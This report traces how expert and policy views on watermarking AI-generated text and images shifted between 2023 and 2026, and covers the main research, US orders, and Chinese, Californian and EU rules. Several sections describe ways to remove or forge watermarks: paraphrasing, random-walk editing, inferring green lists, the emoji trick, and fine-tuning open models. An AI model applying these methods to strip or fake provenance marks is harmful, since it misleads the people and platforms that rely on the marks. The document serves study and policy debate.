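# How expert opinion on AI watermarking changed from 2023 to 2026

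## What watermarking was expected to do in 2023, and who doubted it

An AI watermark is a hidden pattern in a generative model's output, such as a slight bias in word choice or changes to pixels or sound too small for people to notice. The company that runs the model adds the pattern, and a matching detector can later find it. Researchers were hiding marks in digital images by the mid-1990s, long before convincing AI fakes became easy to make. In late May 2023 an AI-generated image of the Pentagon on fire went viral, and financial markets dipped, as Claire Leibowicz of the nonprofit Partnership on AI recounted in MIT Technology Review's *Why watermarking AI-generated content won’t guarantee trust online* (2023). By the end of October, fifteen companies had promised the White House that they would develop ways to identify AI-made content, and President Biden had included watermarking in an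 executive order.

Journalists and officials often used "watermarking" to mean provenance metadata or visible labels too. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. The main open standard for it is C2PA, which Microsoft and Adobe were already adopting in 2023. A camera can sign a genuine photograph with this metadata, which an AI watermark cannot do. But the record is separate from the image itself, and anyone can remove it, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *Beyond Watermarks*. A visible label is a notice for people to read, like the agency name that Getty Images prints across its stock photos.

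Other detectors need no watermark and guess from style or small flaws, but they worked badly on text. Debora Weber-Wulff, a plagiarism researcher in Berlin, tested twelve of them with colleagues. The best were less than 80 percent accurate at spotting machine-written text, and many did little better than chance, according to Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough*. OpenAI had just taken its own detector offline because it was so inaccurate. This failure probably explains much of watermarking's appeal, since a deliberate pattern ought to be easier to find than an accident of style. But only a positive result from a watermark detector means much. If it finds nothing, the content may come from a person, from a model that adds no mark, or from someone who has removed the mark.

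Nobody seems to have polled experts on watermarking repeatedly, so the evidence for a change in their opinion comes from named people's statements and institutions' publications. This evidence is weaker than a poll because journalists are more likely to call a researcher who has just broken a watermark, and companies have products to sell. The nearest thing to a survey in 2023 was a set of interviews by Scientific American that August, in which every expert asked about watermarking thought it would not be enough on its own.

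### The green-token watermark

In January 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known design for watermarking text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. Between the scoring and the drawing, the watermarking software combines the preceding token with a secret key to produce random-looking numbers, which it uses to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.

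The bonus makes the model more likely to pick a green word when many words would fit about equally well, but it is too small to change the choice when only one fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack". The lists change with every token, so no word is always green and a reader notices nothing odd.

The detector needs the key but not the model. (The design also has a public version, in which anyone can run the test.) It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens, and works out how surprising that count would be in text whose writer knew nothing of the lists. With lists of equal size, $G$ green tokens among $T$ give

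$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. If the detector counts 140, then $z = 40/7.07 \approx 5.7$, which is above the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used. Unmarked text should cross that threshold about three times in 100,000. If someone rewrites the passage and the count falls to 120, then $z \approx 2.8$ and the detector misses the watermark. Lowering the threshold to 2.8 would catch it, but would also flag roughly one human passage in 400, too many for a university with thousands of essays to check.

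When Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, marked passages of 200 tokens averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4 percent of the passages. Most of the passages it missed were ones where the model had little choice of words, such as near-copies of text it had memorized. Computer code raises the same difficulty. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award that summer at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

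Kirchenbauer and colleagues also acknowledged that their watermark could not stop everyone. They designed it for proprietary models and assumed that any public model available to an attacker would be much weaker. They pointed out that someone with an equally strong unwatermarked model would have no need for the watermarked one. The scheme therefore depended on a gap in quality between closed and open models.

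### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. The fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), made the promise sound broad. It said users would know when "content" came from AI, through technical mechanisms "such as a watermarking system".

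The full promise, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is much narrower. The companies agreed to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for audio or visual content. The promise did not cover text, such as ChatGPT's writing, and a company could comply by using signed metadata without building a watermark.

The commitments had further limits. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, where GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2 were already available. They also covered only systems that a company introduced after developing its marking system. Content that people could easily distinguish from reality was exempt, as were the default voices of AI assistants. The companies would build tools to check whether content came from their own systems. The mark had to identify the service or model,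 but not the user.

A White House official told reporters on the day of the announcement that there was "technical work to be done" and that the promise applied to audio and visual content, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Titans Promise Watermarks to Expose AI Creations*. Eight more companies, including Adobe, Nvidia and Stability, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's accompanying *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) kept the same wording on provenance and watermarking. No company had promised to watermark text, but Anthropic and Google now both watermark what their chatbots write, according to CEPA's *AI’s Rubberstamp*.

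### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, had a more ambitious stated aim than the July text. The administration would help develop labels and provenance tools so that Americans could determine when content is AI-generated "and when it is not". Watermarking cannot show that content is not AI-generated, because AI-generated content can also lack a watermark.

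The order defined watermarking as embedding information, "which is typically difficult to remove", into AI outputs to verify their authenticity, their origin, or any changes made to them. This time the definition included text, as well as photos, video and audio. The phrase about removal is odd in a definition, because researchers were then arguing about whether watermarks were difficult to remove.

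Section 4.5 required only a report and two sets of guidance. The Secretary of Commerce had 240 days to report on existing and possible methods for authenticating content, labeling it ("such as using watermarking"), detecting it, and preventing AI-made child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images of real people. Guidance on tools and practices was due 180 days after the report. The White House budget office then had another 180 days to tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate the content they publish. If each step took all the time allowed, the last deadline would fall in June 2025, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

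Section 4.5 of Biden's order did not require private developers to mark anything. Section 4.2 did tell the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models, but on watermarking the government asked for a study first. Congress did something similar in the defense act for fiscal 2024, which, according to Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*, provided for a prize competition on detecting and watermarking AI output.

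### What supporters claimed

The week after the July announcement, Andrew Ng, the machine-learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, called watermarking "technically feasible" in *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!* (2023). He considered it the one promise concrete enough to measure, and suggested that in three or six months anyone could see which companies had built a robust system, a weak one, or none.

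But Ng had earlier written a letter titled *Watermarking is a No-Go*. Ng thought then that the technology existed and would at least put up a barrier, but that the first company to adopt it would lose customers. Marketers who feared that search engines would push AI text down the rankings, and students who had not done their homework, would choose a generator that left no mark. The July pledge eased that worry because the big companies were moving together. Ng conceded that it did nothing about open-source systems, where users could switch the mark off.

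The companies were fairly careful too. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a June video clip that he "would love to show" the company's watermarking work "very soon". When Google DeepMind (2023) launched SynthID, its watermark for AI images, at the end of August, it called the tool a "promising technical approach" and admitted in the same sentence that extreme image manipulations could defeat it. Government used the boldest language of the year, in the fact sheet's "ensure that users know" and the order's "difficult to remove".

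### What doubters said

Leibowicz's objections in August were mostly about how watermarking would be defined and used, rather than whether marks would survive. She complained that people used "watermark" to mean different things and so misunderstood one another. Within three weeks of the full text's release, she had noticed that the White House summary differed from it. She also asked who would get to run the detectors, since attackers could use them if everyone had access, but the public would have to trust the large AI companies if only they did. A mark that carried identifying information could also expose someone like a human rights activist who had photographed abuses, though the July text required no user data.

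Leibowicz also worried about how readers would interpret labels. In her 2021 research, one participant took Twitter's "manipulated media" label to mean that the media was manipulating him. Labeling a picture as AI-made also doesn't establish whether what it shows is true. She argued that labeling enough content may lead people to distrust genuine footage too, which would help anyone who wants to dismiss a real recording as fake. Improving the watermark itself would not solve these problems. She still wanted companies to go ahead with disclosure once they had agreed on what it meant.

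Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues in Soheil Feizi's group, also at Maryland, made the technical attack in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, which first appeared in March 2023. They had another language model repeatedly paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens. In the revised version of the paper, the share of watermarked passages that the detector caught fell from 99.3 to 9.7 percent, with the detector set to flag 1 percent of human text by mistake. Human raters still scored 77 percent of the paraphrases highly for keeping the content. The group also showed that an attacker could query a watermarked model many times and learn enough about its lists to write text that the detector would wrongly attribute to the model.

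They argued on theoretical grounds that as AI text becomes more like human text, even the best possible detector gets worse. This most affects detectors that don't rely on a watermark, since a watermark deliberately makes AI text different from human text. According to *I Know You Did Not Write That!* (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues disputed this pessimism, showing that detection should remain possible given enough samples.

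*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (June 2023), by the designers of the green-token mark, reported that the mark was still detectable after people had thoroughly rewritten the text, provided the detector saw about 800 tokens on average. This is mostly consistent with the result from Feizi's group, because a longer text makes a weaker bias detectable, as long as the rewriting leaves some bias behind. In the worked example, rewriting left 60 percent of 200 tokens green and the detector missed the mark. If 60 percent of 800 tokens are green, the count is 480 where chance predicts 400, which gives $z \approx 5.7$ again. This helps with checking essays, but much less with detecting fake reviews or social media posts, which seldom run to 800 tokens. Feizi's group had also used a harsher treatment, up to five rounds of machine paraphrase, and each round can weaken the bias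 further.

In October the group turned to images. In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved that when an attacker adds noise to a picture with a subtle, invisible watermark and then cleans it up with an image model, the detector must either miss more marked images or raise more false alarms on real ones. They also removed stronger watermarks with a different attack and forged watermarks on real pictures. They concluded that a robust watermark would be challenging to design "but not necessarily impossible".

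Feizi was much blunter in person. "We broke all of them," he said of the marks his group had tested, in TRAILS's reprint of *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, an article from the magazine *Wired*. In Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?* he argued that an unreliable watermark provides "zero information". That goes further than the experiments do. They show that a person who sets out to remove or forge a mark can succeed, and leave open how many people will bother. If most of those who pass AI images around never touch the mark, then finding one still tells you something, though less and less as forgery gets easier. (The following month Zhang and colleagues did supply an impossibility proof, under assumptions that *Securing Large Language Models* (2024) calls plausible.)

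The disagreement was largely over how effective a watermark must be to be worth using. Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the same university and one of the designers of the green-token mark, did not contest the findings. "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things," he said in the same *Wired* article. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, similarly compared watermarking in *Scientific American* to a front-door lock, which is worth having even though a burglar can break the door down.

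Florian Kerschbaum, a data-security researcher at the University of Waterloo, was closer to Goldstein and Farid than to Feizi, though he sounded less comfortable with that position. In the university's *Q and A with the experts*, which followed the July pledge, he said that watermarking works if the company generating the content cooperates, and the pledge gave him some hope of this. He added that a skilled attacker could still remove the mark, and that scientists had studied the problem for decades but still relied mainly on trial and error. He told Scientific American that watermarking was "one of the few technical alternatives that we have available", and that nobody could predict how reliable it would be.

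## Why doubts grew: removal, forgery and open-weight models

Watermarking fails if someone removes the mark or forges it on content the model never produced, or if the model never adds one. Making a mark harder to remove can make it easier to forge, and doesn't help with models that add no mark. The best-known results after 2023 concern removal, but missing marks were probably the bigger problem in practice.

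### Removal

The Maryland researchers had broken particular watermarks, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues made an argument about all watermarks in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They called a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without badly damaging the content. A "weak" watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of altered words. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if two premises hold.

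The attacker must be able to tell whether one response to a prompt is as good as another. They must also be able to make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes in a row must be able to turn one good response into almost any other.

An attacker who can make small changes to a response and judge its quality can keep changing it, rejecting any change that makes it worse. Eventually the result is close to a random pick from all the good responses to that prompt. A detector that rarely raises false alarms can flag only a small fraction of those responses as marked, so the attacker's final version almost certainly carries no mark. The attacker doesn't need the secret key, or even to know which watermark the company uses.

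The proof assumes that the attacker needs text of the same quality, but not necessarily with the same meaning. A student who hands in a machine-written essay, for example, needs only an essay that would earn the same grade, so the attack can change the meaning, which a paraphrase cannot. Zhang and colleagues defended the premise about judging quality by arguing that checking is usually easier than writing, and they expected both premises to become easier to satisfy as models improved.

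They also tried the attack on three text watermarks, including the green-token mark. The green-token mark's average $z$ fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and all three marks ended below 1.645, a level that unmarked text exceeds 5 percent of the time. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack and rated the originals only slightly better, with average scores of about −0.07 to −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

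*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the theorem's premises hold for real text. In the theorem, the number of steps the attack needs grows in proportion to $1/(1-g)$, where $g$ measures how slowly the text loses its connection to the starting point ($g$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of probabilities for moving from one text to another). Nobody can calculate $g$ for all possible essays, so the researchers asked language models which of two starting texts a heavily edited text had come from. If the edits had erased all trace of the origin, the models would have done no better than chance. In 4,555 tests, some after 1,000 edits, Llama 3.1 got nearly 99 percent right, and two stronger models resolved the rest.

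To test the other premise, the group checked automated judges against the verdicts of people who had compared 795 edited texts with the originals. The best judge had an F1 score of 77.4 percent, which the paper's abstract calls accuracy. F1 penalizes both wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting a text. An attack that relies on hundreds of such judgments will accept some edits that spoil the text and reject others that would have helped.

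The group then ran the attack itself, testing seven editing methods against three watermarks. On average, the attack removed the watermark 26.1 percent of the time. Ten volunteers compared the originals with up to 20 successful edits for each pairing of method and watermark, and on average judged about 60 percent of the edits to be worse. Counting only removals that preserved quality, the attack succeeded 10.5 percent of the time.

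The theorem is still valid, since its conclusion is conditional on its premises. As a practical result, however, 10.5 percent is probably too reassuring, because it averages over clumsy methods, such as swapping single words, that a sensible attacker would drop. With the best method for each watermark, the rates after human review were roughly 18, 23 and 49 percent. The tracing test is also stricter than it needs to be, because a text can be recognizably descended from its original and still have lost the mark. Sentence-by-sentence rewriting removed one of the marks 75 percent of the time before human review, yet the models could trace every text edited this way. Harel-Canada and colleagues also acknowledged that better automated judges might make the attack workable, and the judges they used date from early 2025 or before.

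They were also unsure whether the attack's small edits could reach every good answer to a prompt, and they could not test this. A story like *Star Wars* and one like *The Lord of the Rings* might both be good answers to the same prompt, but a series of small edits from one to the other would probably produce versions too muddled for any competent judge to accept. If good texts fall into separate groups like this, the attack may never leave the group it started in. Making bigger edits or allowing a temporary drop in quality might get around the problem.

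The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* (2025) reported that a tool removed image watermarks more than half the time across different AI models, including ones that use Google's SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature.

In all these tests, a removal succeeds if the watermark detector finds nothing and the content still looks or reads well. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) argued that an attacker also wants the picture to pass as ordinary. (Ateniese had also worked on the impossibility theorem.) They trained detectors to recognize the output of six removal tools, including Waterloo's. Each detector caught at least 99 percent of the images its tool had processed when set to wrongly flag about 1 percent of clean images. In a separate check of 750 outputs from five of the tools, only one had lost its watermark, stayed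 close enough to the original picture and escaped the new detector.

This makes removal look much less complete than it did in the earlier studies, but it doesn't restore the watermark's function. Each detector was trained on examples of the removal tool it was meant to detect, so the results may not carry over to a new tool. A positive result shows only that someone has run the picture through a remover, which can also happen to a genuine photograph. A platform that screened ten million clean pictures a day at a 1 percent error rate would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. Goonatilake and Ateniese also showed that, under idealized assumptions, a remover could leave no trace at all.

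### Forgery

Someone who forges a watermark can make a company appear responsible for text its model did not produce, or make a real photograph look AI-generated. A detector's low false-positive rate does not protect against this, because it applies only to content from people who are not trying to trigger the detector.

In 2024 a team at ETH Zürich attacked five green-list text watermarks. The team worked out each watermark's rules from a marked model's answers to many prompts, and could then forge the watermark about 80 percent of the time and remove it about 85 percent of the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*. Feizi, whose Maryland group had described the same weakness in 2023, said the findings showed that it extended to the most advanced chatbots in use. Robin Staab of the Zürich team said that current watermarks did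 not meet regulators' requirements.

But not everyone who has broken a watermark opposes watermarking. Staab's colleague Nikola Jovanović still thought watermarks were the most promising way to detect AI-generated content. He told MIT Technology Review, "If it's better than nothing, it is still useful."

Forgery is hard to prevent even when the secret rules don't leak. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at universities, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pointed out that a mark cannot be both robust to editing and impossible to forge in the strict sense. Suppose a chatbot writes a page of sound medical advice and someone inserts the word "not" in one sentence. A robust detector will still find the mark, and the company behind the chatbot will appear to have given dangerous advice.

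Zhao and colleagues propose running two tests on the same marked text. A tolerant test that accepts edited text would be used for questions like whether a student used a chatbot, while a strict test that accepts only the model's exact words would be used for blaming a company. This seems sensible, but anyone reading a result must know which test produced it. In its January 2024 guide, Brookings was less worried about forgery in general and expected evasion to be the more common attack.

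### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. Software that runs alongside the model adds most text watermarks, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer controls that software. Brookings noted that disabling the watermark can be as simple as deleting a few lines of code. Unlike the removal attacks, this does not damage the text.

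A developer can instead train the mark into the weights, so that the model itself produces green tokens more often and no separate software is needed. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such marks survive the changes users commonly make to open models: compressing them to fit on smaller machines, merging them with other models, and fine-tuning them (training them further on the users' own data). The researchers put several kinds of mark into the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, made these changes, and had each altered model write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the percentage of passages in which the detector found the mark, for a trained-in version of the green-token mark and for GaussMark, which adds a secret pattern of small random changes to some of the weights. The researchers set the detector to flag 5 percent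 of unmarked text by mistake.

| Change to the model | Green-token mark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99 | 95–97 |
| Removal of half the weights | 98–100 | 91–97 |
| Equal merger with the unmarked original | 50 | 68 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35 | 48 |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 29 |

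Compression hardly affects the marks because it is meant to preserve the model's behavior, which includes the marks. Fine-tuning weakens them because it is meant to change that behavior. The figures for fine-tuning on mathematics somewhat overstate how well the marks survive, since the test passages were continuations of news stories and the marks faded faster in the subject the model was trained on. A lighter and very popular kind of fine-tuning weakened the marks less, but after 2,500 steps on web text it still cut detection of the green-token mark to 52 percent.

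This can happen by accident. Someone who adapts an open model to write in their company's style may erase most of the watermark without knowing it was there.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that training on more marked text helps the mark survive fine-tuning. They trained the green-token mark into versions of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detector caught 81 to 91 percent of passages after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with 48 percent for the usual method. On web text the gain was smaller, from 47 percent to around 60. They warned that training a full-sized model this way would be expensive.

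By late 2026, fine-tuning was still the main weakness of watermarks for open models. *OpenStamp* (2026) described a newer watermark and tested it against both ordinary fine-tuning and deliberate removal. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) then measured how well that watermark survived in two open models of about 7 billion parameters. After compression or the removal of 30 percent of the weights, their detector caught between 85.6 and 94.8 percent of watermarked texts. After 500 steps of a lighter form of fine-tuning, it caught 28.8 percent from one model and 11.6 percent from the other. It raised no false alarms on 500 texts from each unmarked model, so the detections it did make were still reliable.

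Even a watermark that nobody could remove would cover only models whose developers chose to add one. The green-token design also depended on a gap in quality between open and closed models, and that gap was closing. In 2025 Gloaguen and colleagues described the newest Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models as close to the best closed ones. An open model doesn't have to be the best available to write a passable essay or a fake review, and the unmarked copies people have already downloaded will keep working whatever developers do next.

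### How many image generators marked their output

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined how often marks were missing in practice across 50 widely used image generators. Ten came from companies that run their own models, such as OpenAI and Google, and 30 were apps and websites from the top results in Apple's App Store and Google Search. The other ten were popular models and apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models.

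The researchers made at least two pictures with each system, one of "a PhD student" and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata, ran the publicly available watermark detectors, and read each system's documentation and any public code.

They found some machine-readable marking in 19 of the 50 systems (38 percent), including systems that used only metadata. Only eight systems (16 percent) used an invisible watermark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. Four systems put a visible label on the deepfake automatically, and another five did so only in the free version or if the user chose it.

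Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their pictures, but only two of the ten systems on Hugging Face and nine of the 30 apps and websites did. Many of these smaller services used models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which both supply watermarking code with some of their models. The researchers found no trace of that watermark in most of them. Probably few of these services meant to deceive anyone, and the marking step was lost somewhere between the developer and the app.

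The study counts systems rather than images, so a little-known app has the same weight as ChatGPT, and the share of all AI images that carried a mark may have been well above 38 percent. The researchers may also have missed marks for which no public detector existed. They ran their tests before the EU's marking rules applied, so the low numbers measure voluntary marking, not violations of the law.

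### What Brookings and Mozilla still expected of watermarks

Policy institutions had lowered their expectations well before most of this evidence appeared. Six months after the White House commitments, Siddarth Srinivasan, who wrote the Brookings guide, thought the prospect of a tool that could always identify AI-generated content was "increasingly slim".

Srinivasan still considered watermarks more accurate and harder to evade than other ways of detecting AI content. He thought the realistic aim was to make evasion hard enough that most output from popular commercial models stayed identifiable. He expected watermarks to be of limited use against election or disaster misinformation, because a malicious person could pick a model that adds no mark and the public has little time to check. He also saw little point in requiring watermarks on open-source models if bad actors could easily remove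 them, and suggested that policymakers might focus on businesses that offer such models to the public.

A month later, the Mozilla Foundation published a similar assessment, *In Transparency We Trust?* Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) rated the "fitness" of machine-readable methods, including watermarks, as fair and that of visible or audible labels as low, though they described the rating as purely subjective. Much of their doubt would apply even to a watermark nobody could remove. For example, someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video has already been harmed by the time viewers learn that it is fake.

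The uses these writers still saw for watermarks are mostly ones where few people have a reason to cheat. One is keeping AI-generated material out of the data used to train new models, since too much of it can make those models worse. Zhao and colleagues gave this as an example of a job that even an easily removed watermark can do, because the person who made a picture loses nothing when a company leaves it out. Despite their theorem, Zhang and colleagues thought weak watermarks could also make cheating on assignments and producing misinformation more expensive or inconvenient.

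Despite their lower expectations, Mozilla researchers Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh did not want less watermarking. They recommended prioritizing machine-readable marks over visible labels, and argued that disclosure should be mandatory because people with bad intentions would ignore a voluntary scheme.

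## The United States withdraws its policy while China and the EU require marking

In November 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the study that President Biden's 2023 order had called for. President Trump revoked the order two months later. The study surveyed research on removing and forging watermarks, and reported that researchers had found ways to remove most current ones.

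Some of these methods need no skill. A user can ask a chatbot to put an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis. A detector like the green-token one then rebuilds its lists from the wrong preceding words and doesn't detect the watermark. Audio watermarks survived the kinds of distortion their designers had trained them on much better than other kinds. NIST also worried that people would stop paying attention to watermarks if forgery became common.

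NIST concluded that no technique was a comprehensive solution on its own, but it did not advise against watermarking and suggested combining techniques. A hidden mark could survive as a picture moved between platforms, while signed metadata could give more information to anyone who received the file intact. NIST left open how far the effort of removing a mark would deter malicious people, and its list of research topics included how often people try to remove or forge marks and how often they succeed. Feizi and Goldstein had disagreed in 2023 partly because these rates were unknown.

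### Why the federal policy ended

Trump revoked Biden's order, along with dozens of others, on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed his own AI order, Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence. Its stated reasons are that existing policies were holding back American innovation and that AI systems should be free of ideological bias. Neither of Trump's orders mentions watermarking or the weaknesses NIST had described.

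The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats synthetic media mainly as a problem for the courts, where someone might submit a fake recording as evidence. It recommends that NIST consider turning a program that evaluates deepfake detectors into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark, and that the Justice Department look at new rules of evidence. The plan does not mention watermarking, which makes some sense for courts, since someone fabricating evidence is unlikely to choose a generator that marks its output.

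In these texts, officials objected to the burden of regulation, an objection that would have applied even if watermarks had worked perfectly. They may have had technical doubts that they did not write down, but the texts contain no evidence that such doubts caused the reversal. There was also little to reverse, because Biden's order had never required private developers to mark anything.

### California's law

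California went further than either president with its AI Transparency Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. The act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in the content their systems make, identifying the company, the system and the time of creation. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Companies must also offer users a visible label and a free detection tool. An October 2025 amendment moved the act's starting date from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

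California's law does not require AI-generated text to be marked, though summaries of the law differ on this point. The statute mentions text when it defines a generative AI system, but its sections on disclosure and detection list only images, video and audio.

The amendment also covers open-weight models. From January 1, 2027, sites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer any that omit the required disclosures. Large online platforms will have to show users the provenance data they find in content, and may not knowingly remove it. The rule for download sites addresses a gap that the EU left open, but it may have little effect, because a model can comply when its developer uploads it and lose most of its watermark once someone fine-tunes it, as Gloaguen and colleagues found.

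### China's labeling rules

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025, together with a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025. AI services must put a label that people can see or hear on content that might mislead, such as chatbot text, cloned voices and realistic scenes. The standard specifies details such as the size of the lettering, which on a picture must be at least 5 percent as tall as the picture's shortest side. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labeling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

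Besides labels, China's measures require services to record in the file's metadata that AI made the content, which company supplied it, and a reference number. They encourage watermarking in the strict sense but don't require it.

Because metadata is easy to strip, the measures also give online platforms a role. A platform must check the metadata of uploaded content and tell viewers when the metadata identifies it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform tells viewers that it may be AI-generated. If the uploader declares nothing but the platform finds a label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected to be AI-generated. The measures also forbid maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the marks, or supplying tools for doing so.

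The Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead regulator, has announced penalties against accounts that posted AI content without labels. The announcements show that the rules are being enforced, but they cover only the content the regulator caught. Judging how well the system works would require an estimate of how much unlabeled content goes undetected.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark that others can detect. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work with other companies' systems), but only "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for cost and the state of the art. The article does not mention watermarks, so providers can in principle use any method that meets these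 four requirements. Deployers, the organizations that use the systems, have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly.

The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to give systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. The lawmakers said the extra four months would let companies adapt without disrupting the market, and did not cite doubts about whether marking works. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

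The Commission also wrote guidelines on who and what the article covers. They include exceptions for short outputs, source code, translations and standard editing, according to Stephenson Harwood's *European Commission Adopts Guidelines on Article 50 Transparency Obligations*. In July the Commission approved the content, but it had to wait for translations of the guidelines before formally adopting them, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The guidelines do not apply until they are formally adopted.

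### What the Code of Practice asks for

Most of the technical detail is in a voluntary code that six independent experts wrote for the Commission and published on June 10, 2026. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues started from the same judgment as NIST. They wrote that in most cases no single marking technique meets all four of the law's requirements.

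Companies that sign the Code must therefore add both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to audio, images, video and text in files such as PDFs. The metadata records that AI generated or altered the content, and the watermark should remain if someone strips the metadata. The Code makes an exception for closed products, such as a device whose output cannot leave it.

Text that people can copy and paste has nowhere to keep metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone and requires one when the text is longer than 200 tokens. At that length, the green-token detector caught nearly all unedited passages, but a moderate rewrite could hide the mark.

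Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledged that text watermarks may be less reliable, and let companies restrict the text detector for now to verified experts, including journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and universities, and public authorities. Someone reading a suspicious product review may therefore have no way to check it.

For other media, the detector must be open to the general public if the public may see the content. It must also be free, although a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users of an expensive detector. Companies must delete uploaded content as soon as they have checked it. If a company closes, it must give its detector to the authorities so that they can still recognize its old content.

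The Code makes detectors that work without a mark optional, because its drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the law's requirements. The American plan does nearly the reverse, leaving out watermarks and proposing a benchmark for such detectors. The two governments have different uses in mind. A court can have a specialist examine one disputed recording, but a platform needs a detector that is fast and cheap enough to run on millions of files.

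### How the open-weight requirement disappeared

The Code's first draft proposed stricter rules for open models. In December 2025, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) proposed in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories who release open-weight models train a mark into the weights. Another measure would have required signatories that supply any kind of generative model to implement marking of its output before putting the model on the market. This was meant to help smaller companies that build apps on other people's models.

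The drafters already knew this protection would be weak. Their glossary called the security of a mark in a downloadable model "inherently limited" because the model has to contain the secret key in some form, so anyone who downloads it has, at least implicitly, what they need to attack the mark.

By March 2026, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) had dropped the requirement in the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They explained in the introduction that they had made measures beyond the AI Act's obligations voluntary. Article 50(2) binds the providers of AI *systems*, and a set of weights is a model that someone else may build into a system. The final Code only "encourages" model developers to add watermarks, and it defines that word to mean that the measure is purely voluntary. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* called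 this a significant change.

The drafters gave a legal reason for dropping the measure. They had already described the technical weakness of marks in open weights in the document that proposed it, so the change is weak evidence that they had come to think such marks do not work. Feasibility also came up in the consultation, which may have made the measure easier to drop.

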